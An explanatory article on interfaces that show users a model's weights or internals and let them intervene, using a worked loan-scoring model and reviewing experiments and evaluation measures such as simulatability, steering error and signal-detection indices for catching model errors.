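# Interfaces that show users a model's parameters and outcomes and let them intervene within limits

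## What does such an interface show, and what can the user change?

A machine-learning model turns inputs into an output using numbers that training has adjusted to fit past data. Banks use such models to score loan applications, email programs use them to sort messages, and chatbots use them to produce text. Most people who work with these systems or are affected by their results see only the inputs and outputs. Some interfaces also show part of what happens in between, such as the weights in a credit score, the concepts an image classifier has detected or the internal state of a chatbot, and let the user change some of it within limits.

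Designers of these interfaces want to reduce the *black-box problem*, in which people who work with a model or are affected by it cannot tell how it reaches its outputs and so cannot check or correct them. The problem differs between these two groups. An *operator*, such as a loan officer, uses the model to make a decision. An *affected person*, such as the loan applicant, is the subject of that decision and often never sees the interface.

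### Where the opacity comes from

The simplest cause of opacity is secrecy, since a company that owns a model may keep its workings to itself. Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, pointed out that developers released most of the powerful large language models of the time (the systems behind chatbots) either through a restricted connection or not at all, so outsiders could not reach the weights. A display ends this kind of opacity, but only if the owner agrees to it, and owners have reasons to refuse. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, warn that a person who can question a model freely may learn enough to copy it or game it.

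Lack of expertise is a separate obstacle, because people who do not know what a weight does cannot interpret one. Good design can help a great deal. *Transferable XAI* (2026) presents a table that lists each value beside its weight, so that readers can work out the explained prediction themselves. According to the paper, the table requires some numeracy, though participants in early trials could follow it. Few designers have tried to show non-experts the internals of neural networks. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) classifies eleven existing interfaces and counts only three as meant for lay users. Only one of those three lets users change anything, while the other two are view-only.

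The model's complexity also limits what an interface can show. Even an expert with full access cannot follow hundreds of billions of numbers, and in 2023 Liao and Vaughan knew of no technique that gave a complete picture of what a large language model had learned or how it produced an answer. Researchers have since become better at interpreting parts of these models, but Huang and colleagues still list serious gaps. A single concept can split across several internal features, and tools that put a model's internal state into words may produce descriptions that the computation does not support. A display can therefore show all of a model with a handful of weights, but only part of a chatbot, and somebody has to choose which part.

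### A model small enough to show whole

Take a loan model with three inputs:

z = −1.0 + 0.8 × income − 1.2 × missed payment + 0.5 × job tenure

Income and job tenure are on a standardised scale, and missed payment is 1 if the applicant's file contains one and 0 otherwise. The result, z, is the logarithm of the odds that the applicant will repay. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability, and the bank approves the loan if that probability is at least 0.5, meaning z is at least 0. An applicant with all three values at 1 gets z = −0.9 and a probability of 0.29, so the bank refuses the loan.

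The four numbers −1.0, 0.8, −1.2 and 0.5 are *parameters*. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every applicant. An *activation* is an intermediate number that the model computes for a particular input, so it changes from applicant to applicant. The closest thing to one in this small model is z = −0.9, while a large neural network computes an enormous number of them for each input. The *outcome* is the final result, here the score of 0.29 or the refusal based on it. An *explanation* is an account of why the model produced that outcome, for example that the missed payment lowered the log-odds by 1.2.

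*Transparency* and *controllability* are harder to define. Liao and Vaughan note that transparency has no agreed definition, and their own includes understanding how to control a model's outputs as well as how the model works. Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues (2024), in *The European Commitment to Human-Centered Technology*, observe that "transparency" sounds like a measurable property of the object, as with glass, whereas "explainability" and "controllability" refer back to the people using it. The more useful definitions of both terms include users. Transparency is how far users can find out what the model does and why, as tested by what they can then predict or detect. Controllability is how reliably users can bring about the change they intend without unwanted side effects. Both differ from feeling informed or in charge, which researchers measure separately.

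### The model's own numbers, or somebody's approximation

Anyone who does the sum above gets the same score as the bank, because the display contains the full model. Sokol and Flach call this ante-hoc transparency, or transparency by design. Many banks would rather use a model too large to print, and they usually turn to a post-hoc tool, which computes an explanation afterwards without changing the model. Huang and colleagues note that LIME and SHAP, two well-known tools, use only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME, for instance, varies the input around one case, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model, called a *surrogate*, that imitates the real one near that case.

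A surrogate's weights can look just like a model's own on screen. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) showed people an explanation called "Weights", which was a logistic regression (the same type of formula as the loan model) standing in for the AI. It kept the AI's prediction separate from the explainer's, since the two can disagree. *Transferable XAI* went further by showing participants the percentage error between the explainer and the AI system during training. That seems right, because without such a figure, even a user who has mastered the explanation can't tell how well it fits the model.

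The difference matters even more once the user can change something. Suppose the bank's real model is a large neural network and the four loan weights come from a surrogate. A user who drags the −1.2 weight to −0.6 changes the surrogate, but no applicant's real score changes. For the slider to affect real scores, developers have to apply the change to the bank's model. Teso, Alkan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning*, describe several ways to do this, including retraining the model with a penalty for departing from the user's correction and adjusting its output afterwards.

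Exploring an explanation can still be useful. Sokol and Flach built a system that lets people question a decision tree by asking what would have happened if some fact about the case had been different. Our loan applicant could learn that either a clean payment record or an income of 2.125 on the standardised scale would have brought approval. These answers are correct, but getting them doesn't change the model or the refusal.

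### Five places to intervene

An *intervention* is a change a user makes to alter the result. The user can change the input, a concept or activation, a parameter, or the outcome, or ask a human to look at the case again.

**Input.** Suppose the missed payment is a clerical error and the applicant paid on time. Changing the 1 to a 0 gives z = 0.3 and a probability of 0.57, and the bank approves. Only this applicant's score changes. The correction will help with the next application only if somebody makes it in the bank's records rather than on a one-off form. The score would change in the same way if the applicant had in fact missed the payment, so a bank will want evidence. A chatbot user who rewrites a prompt is also intervening at the input because, as Liao and Vaughan explain, a prompt alters the model's behaviour without changing its parameters.

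**Concept or activation.** Many models work in stages. Suppose the bank feeds in raw account statements, a first stage detects whether they contain a missed payment, and the loan formula uses the result. The first stage mistakes a transfer delayed by a bank holiday for a missed payment and outputs a 1. An officer who changes that value to 0 gets the same 0.57 as before, but the statements and the detector are unchanged, so the detector will make the same mistake with the next late transfer. Models with named concepts in the middle are called *concept bottleneck models*. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) distinguishes replacing a concept's predicted value with the true one, which repairs a single case, from adjusting the parameters that turn concepts into a prediction.

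Chatbots have no such middle layer, but users can sometimes alter activations while the model runs, a technique called *steering*. TalkTuner displays a chatbot's internal estimate of the user's demographic attributes and lets the user change it. It is the only interface for lay users in Huang and colleagues' survey that permits changes. Such a change affects the user for as long as the setting stays on.

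**Parameter.** Suppose the loan officer thinks the model penalises missed payments too heavily, and halves the weight from −1.2 to −0.6. The applicant's log-odds rise to −0.3 and the probability to 0.43, which is still a refusal. The change also adds 0.6 to the log-odds of everyone else with a missed payment, so those who previously scored between about 0.35 and 0.50 now get loans. This continues for future applicants until someone changes the weight back. Fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on specialised data, also changes parameters, but on a much larger scale and with side effects that are far harder to predict.

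**Outcome.** An *override* replaces or adjusts the model's result for a single decision without changing the model. If the bank lets officers move a score by at most 0.10, they can raise our applicant's score from 0.29 to 0.39, which is still below the threshold of 0.5. Under that cap, officers can reverse only borderline decisions, where the score is between 0.40 and 0.60. Moving the threshold affects every applicant, much as editing a weight does, although it looks like a change to the outcome.

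**Human review.** The applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision. The request leaves the score at 0.29, and the outcome depends on which of the other powers the reviewer has. A reviewer who can check the payment record may find the error and approve the loan, but one who has only the capped override cannot approve it. The request concerns a single case, though a reviewer who keeps finding the same mistake may have grounds for changing the system.

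Two banks could therefore publish this model with identical screens and give their customers very different prospects. If one lets applicants dispute the record and the other offers only the capped override, a person with the same clerical error gets the loan only at the first bank.

How far a change reaches is partly a design decision too. A bank could let an officer halve the weight for one applicant and restore it automatically afterwards. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, reserves the word "intervention" for temporary changes of this sort and calls a lasting one "reconfiguration". His illustration is an office coffee machine with a knob for adding more water. If the knob affects one cup, the next person finds the machine as usual. If the setting persists, somebody else gets weak coffee and doesn't know why.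 (Other researchers use "intervention" for both, and the broader sense is the more convenient one when comparing interfaces.)

Herrmann also ranks interventions by the mental effort they demand. Rejecting a decision takes the least. Changing the decision, changing the data or rules for the current case, and experimenting to see what a change does all take more. Changing the rules for future cases takes more planning still, and the top level covers cases that affect one another. He derived this order from a psychological theory of how people plan actions and did not test it on users. The loan example gives it some support, since checking one payment record is easier than predicting who will be approved under a new weight.

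### Why transparency and control came to go together

Well before the present wave of AI, researchers in human-computer interaction were linking showing users what a system is doing with letting them change it. In 2001 the concern was offices and homes full of sensors that would act on people's behalf. Bellotti and Edwards argued in *Intelligibility and Accountability* that no sensor could pick up everything that matters to a person's wishes, so systems would have to show users what they had inferred and let them decide. Their example was a thermostat, which displays the temperature it is set to maintain and has a control for changing it. Someone who finds the room hot while the display shows a moderate setting can work out that the equipment is faulty. Without the display, the heating may run just as well, but the occupant no longer knows whether to turn the dial or call a repairman.

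Bellotti and Edwards judged control by how easily a user gets the desired result, and did not think it required constant involvement. They matched the form of control to the degree of doubt about what the user wants. If the doubt is slight, the system can act and give the user an easy way to correct it. If the doubt is significant, the system should ask first, and if it has no basis for a guess, it should present the choices.

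*Intervention User Interfaces* (Schmidt and Herrmann, 2017) argues that highly autonomous devices need joint control by human and machine, which classical interfaces handle badly. Teso and colleagues describe gaps in two lines of research. Work on explanations told people why a model produced its output but left them as "passive observers". Work on interactive training let people correct the model, often without telling them what it had learned, so they had to guess which correction would help. Teso and colleagues propose letting people see the model's reasons and correct the model through those reasons. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) insists that developers build explanation into a system from the start to support human control, because they cannot add it afterwards.

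This argument about design is persuasive, but it does not establish that people given both will understand a model better or catch more of its errors. Huang and colleagues note that earlier explanation tools often had a negligible effect on over-reliance on AI or on task performance. Herrmann cautions that people who must watch a system closely and correct it repeatedly are doing the work it was supposed to do for them. At that point, he would rather see the organisation reconfigure or replace the system.

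## How can one tell whether such an interface works?

Suppose the bank shows its officers the model's four loan weights, each with a slider, and asks what they think. They say they understand the model much better and feel in control of it. Those feelings may determine whether they use the screen at all, but the bank still doesn't know whether they can predict the model's next decision, notice a wrong one, or get the result they want by moving a slider. Researchers need to measure these separately, because people can do well on one and badly on another.

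### Saying one understands, and being able to predict

Researchers usually use rating scales to find out what people think they understand. Participants mark how far they agree with a statement such as "this explanation is easy to understand", often from 1 to 7, and the researcher averages the marks. Some scales measure opinions even though they are named after a skill. *Simulatability* is how well a person can predict the model's output for a given input. Yet Zhang, An and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems*, list under that name a questionnaire item asking whether participants believe they could give an explanation similar to the system's, so a participant who is confident but wrong can still get the top score.

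Users can also give a display low ratings even though it shows accurately what the model is doing. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, separate an explanation's correctness, meaning its faithfulness to the model, from its coherence with what people already believe. They mention an image classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An explanation that highlights the snow looks unreasonable, but it correctly shows how the classifier works. Users asked to rate reasonableness might well prefer an explanation that highlights the animal's face and hides the fault.

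A simulatability test asks for predictions instead. In the forward version, participants see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In the counterfactual version, they also see the output, and then predict what the model would return if the input changed. For the loan model, a forward question might describe an applicant with an income of 1, a clean payment record and a job tenure of 0. The sum gives z = −0.2, so the right answer is "refused". A counterfactual question might take the applicant whom the bank refused earlier and ask what happens without the missed payment. The score is simple:

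simulatability = correct predictions of the model's output / all predictions

When a model has two possible outputs, participants can predict its output correctly about half the time by guessing, so the useful measure is how much their accuracy rises when they receive the explanation.

It also helps to report the prediction score separately for cases in which the model is wrong. People who ignore the explanation and give the true answer will predict an accurate model's outputs quite well, but they will fail when it is wrong. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) describes a test by Kim and colleagues of four ways of explaining image classifiers. Depending on the explanation, participants correctly predicted 43% to 48% of the outputs when the model was right and 33% to 36% when it was wrong. The drop is consistent with participants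 giving the answer they thought was true, though images that confuse a model may also be harder for people.

A good score doesn't guarantee that someone will catch errors. An officer can do the loan sum perfectly and still miss a clerical error in the payment record, because the arithmetic works the same way with a wrong input. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, cite work by Buçinca and colleagues which found that results on simulation tasks are a poor guide to success in real ones. Asking people to find a planted fault is closer to the real job. Nauta and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers change a property of the model and see whether explanations help people discover it. The bank could secretly reverse the sign of the job-tenure weight and count how many officers notice.

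### Feeling in control, and getting the result

Researchers also measure the *sense of control* with rating scales, using items such as "I could get the system to do what I wanted". To measure controllability, they have to set a target in advance, then check whether the user reached it, how many steps it took and what else changed.

A user can feel in control while having little control over the outcome. The officer who halved the missed-payment weight probably felt in control because her applicant's score rose, but the bank still refused the applicant and gave loans to people she had never looked at.

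*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) gives formulas for this kind of failure in chatbots that rewrite text. It treats each text as a point, with one coordinate for each property the user might care about, such as reading difficulty or formality. Let z₀ be the original text, z* the text the user asked for and ẑ the text the chatbot produced. Then:

steering error = ‖z* − ẑ‖

which is the straight-line distance between request and result. The paper splits this distance into two parts. Miscalibration is the part that lies along the requested direction, divided by the size of the requested change, and side effects are the part at right angles to it.

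Suppose a user wants to lower a text's difficulty from 0.8 to 0.4 and keep its formality at 0.5, and the chatbot returns a text with difficulty 0.5 and formality 0.2. The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.3²), or about 0.32. The chatbot fell short by 0.1 on a requested change of 0.4, a miscalibration of 25%. The unrequested 0.3 drop in formality accounts for most of the error.

With activation steering, the side effect may be a loss of ability in an unrelated task. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) therefore computes two differences:

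change in target behaviour = accuracy on the target with steering − accuracy without it

change in capability = accuracy on another task with steering − accuracy without it

If steering raises the target behaviour from 40% to 75% but lowers arithmetic accuracy from 80% to 68%, a benchmark that reported the 35-point gain and not the 12-point loss would make the control look much better than it is.

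The setting itself can also be wrong. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compared the steering strength applied by three chatbots with their users' preferences. When participants set the strength themselves, the setting matched the direction of their preference in 86% of cases, which is high but, as the paper notes, surprisingly short of 100%. A version that asked users to calibrate the setting also reached 86%, but its average error was larger, at 41.4 points compared with 27.8 in the first version. A version designed to learn the preference from the conversation reached 57%, slightly better than chance.

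An early experiment used the number of steps as its measure. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, wanted to know whether people could use an explanation to change a model's output. Their training method, ExpO, makes a model easier for tools such as LIME to explain. It adds a penalty wherever a simple linear formula fits the model badly near a training example. They measured the fit of an explanation g to a model f around a case x as

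fidelity error = average of (g(x′) − f(x′))² over inputs x′ close to x

so a lower number means a more accurate explanation.

Participants saw the predicted price of a house and had to raise it into a target range. They could change one feature at a time by a fixed amount, and got a new explanation after each change. The researchers hid the features' names so that participants couldn't rely on what they knew about houses. Each participant played five rounds with an ExpO model and an ordinarily trained one side by side, from the same starting point. The researchers excluded six of the 60 participants because their extreme step counts suggested they had probably clicked at random. The remaining 54 took 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the ordinary one (p = 0.001). When asked which explanations were more useful for the task, 28 chose the ExpO model's, 11 chose the ordinary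 model's and 15 had no preference.

The number of steps is a better measure than opinions here, but luck affects it. With the ordinary model, pressing "+" sometimes lowered the price because the explanation was wrong, and sometimes made it jump straight into the target range. Plumb and colleagues suspect that such jumps explain why some participants preferred that model. It would also be useful to measure the gap between the change the explanation led people to expect and the change they got.

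The comparison also involved two different models, but a simple algorithm that relied only on the explanations also finished sooner with the ExpO model, which suggests that the explanations did make the difference. No group worked without explanations, so the study shows that better explanations were easier to use, but not how much any explanation helped. Participants changed inputs, never the model, so their changes could not have side effects on other cases.

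### Catching errors as a detection task

Often the user has no target to steer towards. An officer working through a pile of applications has to notice which of the model's decisions are wrong, change those and leave the rest alone. Signal detection theory, a framework for measuring how well an observer tells a signal from background noise, suits this task. The signal is an error by the model, and two rates describe the officer:

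hit rate H = interventions when the model is wrong / cases in which it is wrong

false-alarm rate F = interventions when the model is right / cases in which it is right

Neither rate means much alone, since an officer who overturns every decision has a perfect hit rate. The sensitivity index d′ combines them:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

Z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle, so Z(0.5) = 0 and Z(0.84) is about 1. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) explains what the index represents. Each case gives the observer some amount of evidence, which varies from case to case, and d′ is the distance between the average for signals and the average for noise. At 0, the officer cannot tell the model's errors from its correct decisions. A second number, the criterion c, describes how much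 evidence the officer wants before acting:

c = −½ × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

A positive value means reluctance to intervene, and a negative one means readiness. (Z is infinite at 0 and 1, so an officer who catches every error has no d′ at all. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard repair, replacing those rates with 0.5/n and (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases.)

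Suppose three officers each review the same 200 applications. The model is right on 160 and wrong on 40. An officer intervenes by changing an approval to a refusal or the reverse. All the numbers are invented.

| Officer | Intervenes when model is wrong | Intervenes when model is right | d′ | c | Correct final decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 28 of 40 (70%) | 32 of 160 (20%) | 1.37 | 0.16 | 156 of 200 (78%) |
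| Ben | 16 of 40 (40%) | 8 of 160 (5%) | 1.39 | 0.95 | 168 of 200 (84%) |
| Chloe | 36 of 40 (90%) | 28 of 160 (17.5%) | 2.22 | −0.17 | 168 of 200 (84%) |

For Ana, Z(0.70) is 0.52 and Z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 1.37. She can clearly tell good decisions from bad ones, and she catches 70% of the errors. Yet the bank would do better without her, because the model alone gets 80% of decisions right. Ben is no better at telling good decisions from bad ones, but he intervenes only when he is fairly sure, which raises the result to 84%.

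The arithmetic behind this matters for any interface with an intervention button. If the model is right in a share p of cases, then

team accuracy = p × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × H

and intervening helps only if H / F is greater than p / (1 − p). For a model that is right 80% of the time, the hit rate must be more than four times the false-alarm rate. Ana's ratio is 3.5 and Ben's is 8. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 19, and even Ben would do harm. An interface can therefore improve people's ability to find errors and still lower accuracy, if it also makes them too eager to act.

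Chloe and Ben both reach 84% accuracy, but Ben leaves 24 of the model's errors in place and adds 8 of his own, while Chloe leaves 4 and adds 28. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that equal accuracy can hide such differences, and that researchers comparing kinds of AI support should look at sensitivity and criterion separately. Which officer the bank should prefer depends on what each type of mistake costs. Chloe's d′ shows that she is better at telling the model's errors from its correct outputs, so she could raise her accuracy above Ben's by being more cautious about overriding the model. Ben could improve much less by changing his threshold.

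The index measures what people did, which their powers may limit. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as signal detection but distinguishes it from intervention, which also requires the opportunity and resources to stop or change the system. An officer with only the capped override may spot a clerical error and still be unable to reverse the refusal, so her hit rate would make her look inattentive. Researchers can avoid this by asking participants whether they think the model is wrong before recording what they change. This also works for tasks with more than two possible answers, where someone can spot an error but replace it with another.

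### When following the model is right

*Appropriate reliance* means following the model when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. In the table, that is a low false-alarm rate and a high hit rate. Researchers sometimes just count how often people agree with the model, which can be badly misleading. Ana agrees with it in 70% of cases and Chloe in 68%, so by that count they rely on it about equally. But Chloe's team accuracy is six points higher because more of her disagreements fall on cases the model gets wrong.

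How much to rely on a model also depends on how good the person is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models the taking of AI advice as a detection task and varies both the ability to tell good advice from bad and the general tendency to accept it. When humans and AI are about equally accurate, a neutral tendency works best. When the AI is more accurate, accepting more of its advice improves the result, and when the human is more accurate, it can hurt. (The signal in that model is correct advice, so a negative criterion there means readiness to accept. In the loan table it means readiness to intervene.)

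For this reason, team accuracy should be compared with both the model's accuracy alone and the person's accuracy alone. Ben's 84% with the model beats the model's 80%, but the bank should also measure his accuracy without it. If he scores 88% alone, using the model makes him less accurate, and comparing versions of the screen would not reveal this.

### What researchers have measured so far

Few studies have used these measures, and even fewer have measured control. The framework by Nauta and colleagues divides the quality of an explanation into twelve properties. Six concern content, including correctness and completeness, three concern presentation, such as compactness, and three concern the user. They define controllability, one of the user properties, as how far a user can control, correct or interact with an *explanation*, which is narrower than control over the model.

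In a review of 361 papers published between 2014 and 2020, only two quantified controllability. Both measured how much textual explanations improved after users gave feedback. Of the 312 papers that introduced a new explanation method, 33% presented only examples that looked convincing, and 22% reported a user study.

*How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) surveyed 53 publications up to May 2022, all of which included some kind of user study. Only two (3.8%) evaluated users' ability to control the system, which the survey describes as "a sense of control". More examined how users accomplished a task (26.4%) or assessed the system's effectiveness (37.7%), a category that mixes accuracy with perceived helpfulness.

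Reviews from 2025 suggest that interfaces have become more interactive, but researchers still measure mostly the same things. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) counts 95 interactive interfaces and 47 static ones. Studies most often evaluated trust (33 studies) and understandability (30), while 14 evaluated task performance and 8 evaluated transparency. No measure of control was among the 14 most frequent. Much of the interactivity consists of exploring explanations or asking for more detail, which may be why so few researchers measured control.

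Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 100 articles with user studies. Two measured simulatability and three measured scrutability, which means that users can correct the system's reasoning. Most of the data came from questionnaires. The rest was mainly records of behaviour, such as clicks on an explanation or time spent reading it. These records show attention more than understanding, since someone may spend a long time on a display because they can't make sense of it.

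User studies of any kind are rare in the wider field. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability and found human studies in 128 of them (0.7%). They relied on search terms, so they probably missed some studies that describe their participants in other words. Nauta and colleagues' 22% comes from a much narrower set of papers, those that introduced an explanation method at twelve leading conferences. The true share for the field could be well above 1% and still be small.

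### An experiment with five groups

To find out whether visibility and control each help, the bank could assign officers at random to five groups, all reviewing the same applications. One group gets no support. A second sees only the model's outcome, and a third also sees the weights but cannot change them. A fourth can adjust the weights with sliders that work. The fifth sees the same screen as the fourth, but its sliders do nothing. Suppose the results look like this (again, the numbers are invented):

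| Group | Correct final decisions | Sense of control (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| No support | 70% | not asked |
| Outcome only | 78% | 2.9 |
| Weights visible but fixed | 79% | 3.4 |
| Weights visible and adjustable | 83% | 5.6 |
| Weights visible, sliders do nothing | 79% | 5.3 |

The first two groups differ only in whether officers get the model's advice, which adds eight points. Without the unsupported group, the bank could not tell whether the model helps its officers at all. Showing officers the weights as well as the outcome adds one more point. Without the outcome-only group, the bank would have compared officers who saw the weights with officers who had no support, and attributed the whole nine-point gain to transparency, although eight of those points came from the advice.

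The group with fixed weights makes it possible to separate the effect of seeing the weights from the effect of changing them. If the bank had compared only the outcome-only group with the adjustable one, it would have found a gain of five points but couldn't have told how much came from the display and how much from the sliders. This mistake is easy to make because a designer who adds sliders normally has to show what they control.

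The dummy sliders matter most for claims about control, because people who have something to adjust may look harder at each case, or enjoy the task more, even if the adjustment does nothing. In this example, dummy sliders raise the sense of control from 3.4 to 5.3 and leave accuracy unchanged. Working sliders raise the sense of control by only another 0.3 but improve accuracy by four points. Researchers could not separate these effects without the dummy group, and they could barely tell from ratings alone whether the sliders worked.

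Participants will spot a dummy control at once if they drag a slider and the score doesn't change, so experimenters might present changes as applying only to a later batch, where participants can't easily check them. The experimenters also have to tell participants about the deception afterwards. Researchers have run a placebo experiment of this kind on a content feed, where users rarely know what they would have seen otherwise.

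All four groups that see the model's outcome need the same final say over each decision. Otherwise the adjustable group will do better simply because the others couldn't correct anything. The officers also need to see enough errors. Someone who reviews 20 cases from a model that is right 80% of the time sees about four errors, so her hit rate can take only five values. Planting extra errors solves this problem, but people who find many mistakes become readier to intervene, and their criterion for intervening may not carry over to ordinary work.

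None of the five groups can adjust the model without seeing its weights. If adjustable weights help, the bank will not know whether officers needed to see the weights to adjust them well, or whether a plain dial marked "stricter" and "more lenient" would have helped as much. Testing this requires a sixth group that has working controls but cannot see the model.

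## Does seeing the model's parameters help people understand it and catch its errors?

The bank's five groups were invented, but researchers have run real experiments on showing people a model without giving them control over it. Participants could sometimes try different inputs to see a hypothetical result, but they could not change the model or its output for a real case. Seeing the model often helped people predict its output, but it helped them much less to notice when the model was wrong, and sometimes made them worse at noticing.

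### Two weights or eight

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the most thorough test, a set of four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated what apartments in one New York neighbourhood had sold for. A linear model, the same type of formula as the loan model, gave them a prediction for each apartment.

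All participants saw the same eight facts about an apartment, including its floor area, number of bathrooms and distance from the subway. For some, the model used only floor area and bathrooms, and for others it used all eight facts. Half of each group also saw the model's weights, such as $350,000 per bathroom. The researchers chose apartments for which both models gave the same rounded price, with one exception, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how they presented the model.

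The first experiment had 1,250 participants, some of whom worked without a model. After ten practice apartments, the others guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its actual prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced two measures:

simulation error = |model's prediction − participant's guess of that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − participant's own estimate of the price|

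The first measures simulatability, and the second measures how closely people follow the model. On the ten apartments with ordinary layouts, people who saw two weights predicted the model's output best (p < 0.001). People who saw eight weights predicted it worst, even compared with people who saw none. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, but they found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten.

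People who saw the model's two weights were better at predicting its output, but they followed it no more closely than people whose model had eight hidden weights (p = 0.5). Following it more closely would have helped, because the model was more accurate than the participants on these apartments. In the first experiment, those who saw the two weights reported more confidence in the model's predictions, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but the difference disappeared in the second. Having any model mattered far more, since every group with one did better than the group without.

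The researchers used the last two apartments to test whether people would notice a large error. One had one bedroom and two bathrooms. The other, which the researchers made up, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the second apartment's two extra bathrooms raised its predicted price by $700,000. A sensible participant would have estimated a price well below that prediction.

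Participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the three-bathroom apartment than those who could not (p = 0.003 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second). For the two-bathroom apartment, seeing the weights did not significantly change how far people deviated from the model's price, but those who saw them ended up further from the actual selling price. People without a model estimated that apartment's price more accurately than any group that had one.

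### Did the weights distract people?

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected information overload, in which people studying the weights paid less attention to the apartment. They also considered anchoring, the tendency to keep an estimate close to a number already in view. Participants gave their own price while their guess of the model's prediction was still on the screen. Those who knew the two weights had accurately guessed the model's prediction, which was too high. Those who saw no weights had guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would allow for the odd layout.

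A third experiment, with 1,000 people, provided a clue. Participants priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model, then saw its predictions and revised their prices. The researchers used this design to calculate

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

If someone starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million, they have moved halfway to the prediction, so the weight is 0.5. How far people moved again did not differ significantly between a model with two visible weights and one with eight hidden weights. But this time people who saw the model's weights corrected its errors about as well as everyone else (p = 0.85 for the three-bathroom apartment). They had already looked at each apartment without seeing the weights, and the number on the screen was their own price.

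The fourth experiment tested the overload explanation more directly. Its 800 participants used only the two-weight model and no longer guessed the model's prediction, so they had no such guess to anchor on. Half of them saw a red message whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Two apartments did, both with three bathrooms, and the smaller had only 350 square feet. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices (p < 0.001 for both apartments), so anchoring on their own guesses cannot be the whole explanation. With the message, people moved further from the model's price, and the difference between those who saw the weights and those who didn't was no longer significant (p = 0.996 for the larger apartment and p = 0.10 for the smaller).

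These results fit the overload account, but they don't prove it. The message pointed out the layout, but it also included a request to take the layout into account. The harm also appeared with just two weights on the screen, which seems like too few to overload people. If the number of weights were the problem, participants should have missed many more errors with eight weights than with two, but the researchers saw no strong effect of the number of features on error detection.

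Another possibility is that people who see a simple rule start to use it themselves. In a pilot for the third experiment, participants who had seen the model's two weights on earlier apartments gave first estimates close to the model's prediction before they saw it. The researchers suspect that these participants had learned the weights. Someone who has learned to add $350,000 per bathroom may well find the model's price for a three-bathroom apartment reasonable.

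Both accounts lead to much the same practical advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement before they see the model, warning them about unusual cases, and hiding the weights until someone asks for them. Their third and fourth experiments give some support to the first two suggestions, but they did not test hiding the weights.

### Trying out other inputs

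If a display only lists a model's weights, readers have to calculate the result themselves. A display can also calculate it for them, or let them change an input and see how the result changes. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, tested both approaches with 199 online participants, using a model that sorted applicants to a master's programme into four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". The applicants were fictitious, and changing their details only affected what was displayed on the screen.

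The model combined fifteen attributes. Two groups saw a bar chart of how each attribute's contribution added up to the decision, and two groups saw only the attributes and the decision. Within each pair, one group could change an applicant's details and see the new decision, while the other browsed a fixed set of profiles. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

Participants then answered twelve questions about the model, such as which of two changes would help an applicant more. Some questions hid the attribute names, because people would say that higher grades help even if they had learned nothing about the model. The averages below come from adding the paper's estimated differences to its estimate for the group with the list.

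| Display | Correct answers (of 12) | Self-rated understanding (1–7) | Minutes spent | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attributes only | 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Fixed profiles, workings hidden | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.9 | 4.5 |
| Fixed profiles, workings shown | 6.0 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable profiles, workings hidden | 6.9 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 4.7 |
| Adjustable profiles, workings shown | 7.5 | 5.4 | 11.9 | 4.5 |

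Showing the workings raised scores by 0.6 to 0.8 of a question, and letting people adjust the profiles raised them by 1.5 to 1.8. The paper's summary gives these gains as about one and two questions. According to the summary, all four displays also beat the list, but the paper's regression table shows no significant gain for fixed profiles with hidden workings. Even the best group got more than a third of the answers wrong.

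People took at least twice as long with the adjustable displays as with the list. The adjustable displays also made people feel that they understood the model better, but the bar chart did not. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the chart showed participants how complicated the model was, so they underestimated what they had learned.

None of the displays affected trust. In their comments, some participants said they were uneasy about a machine making such a decision at all, or that they wanted to put their case to a person. This seems reasonable, since knowing how a model weighs test scores doesn't settle whether it should decide who is admitted.

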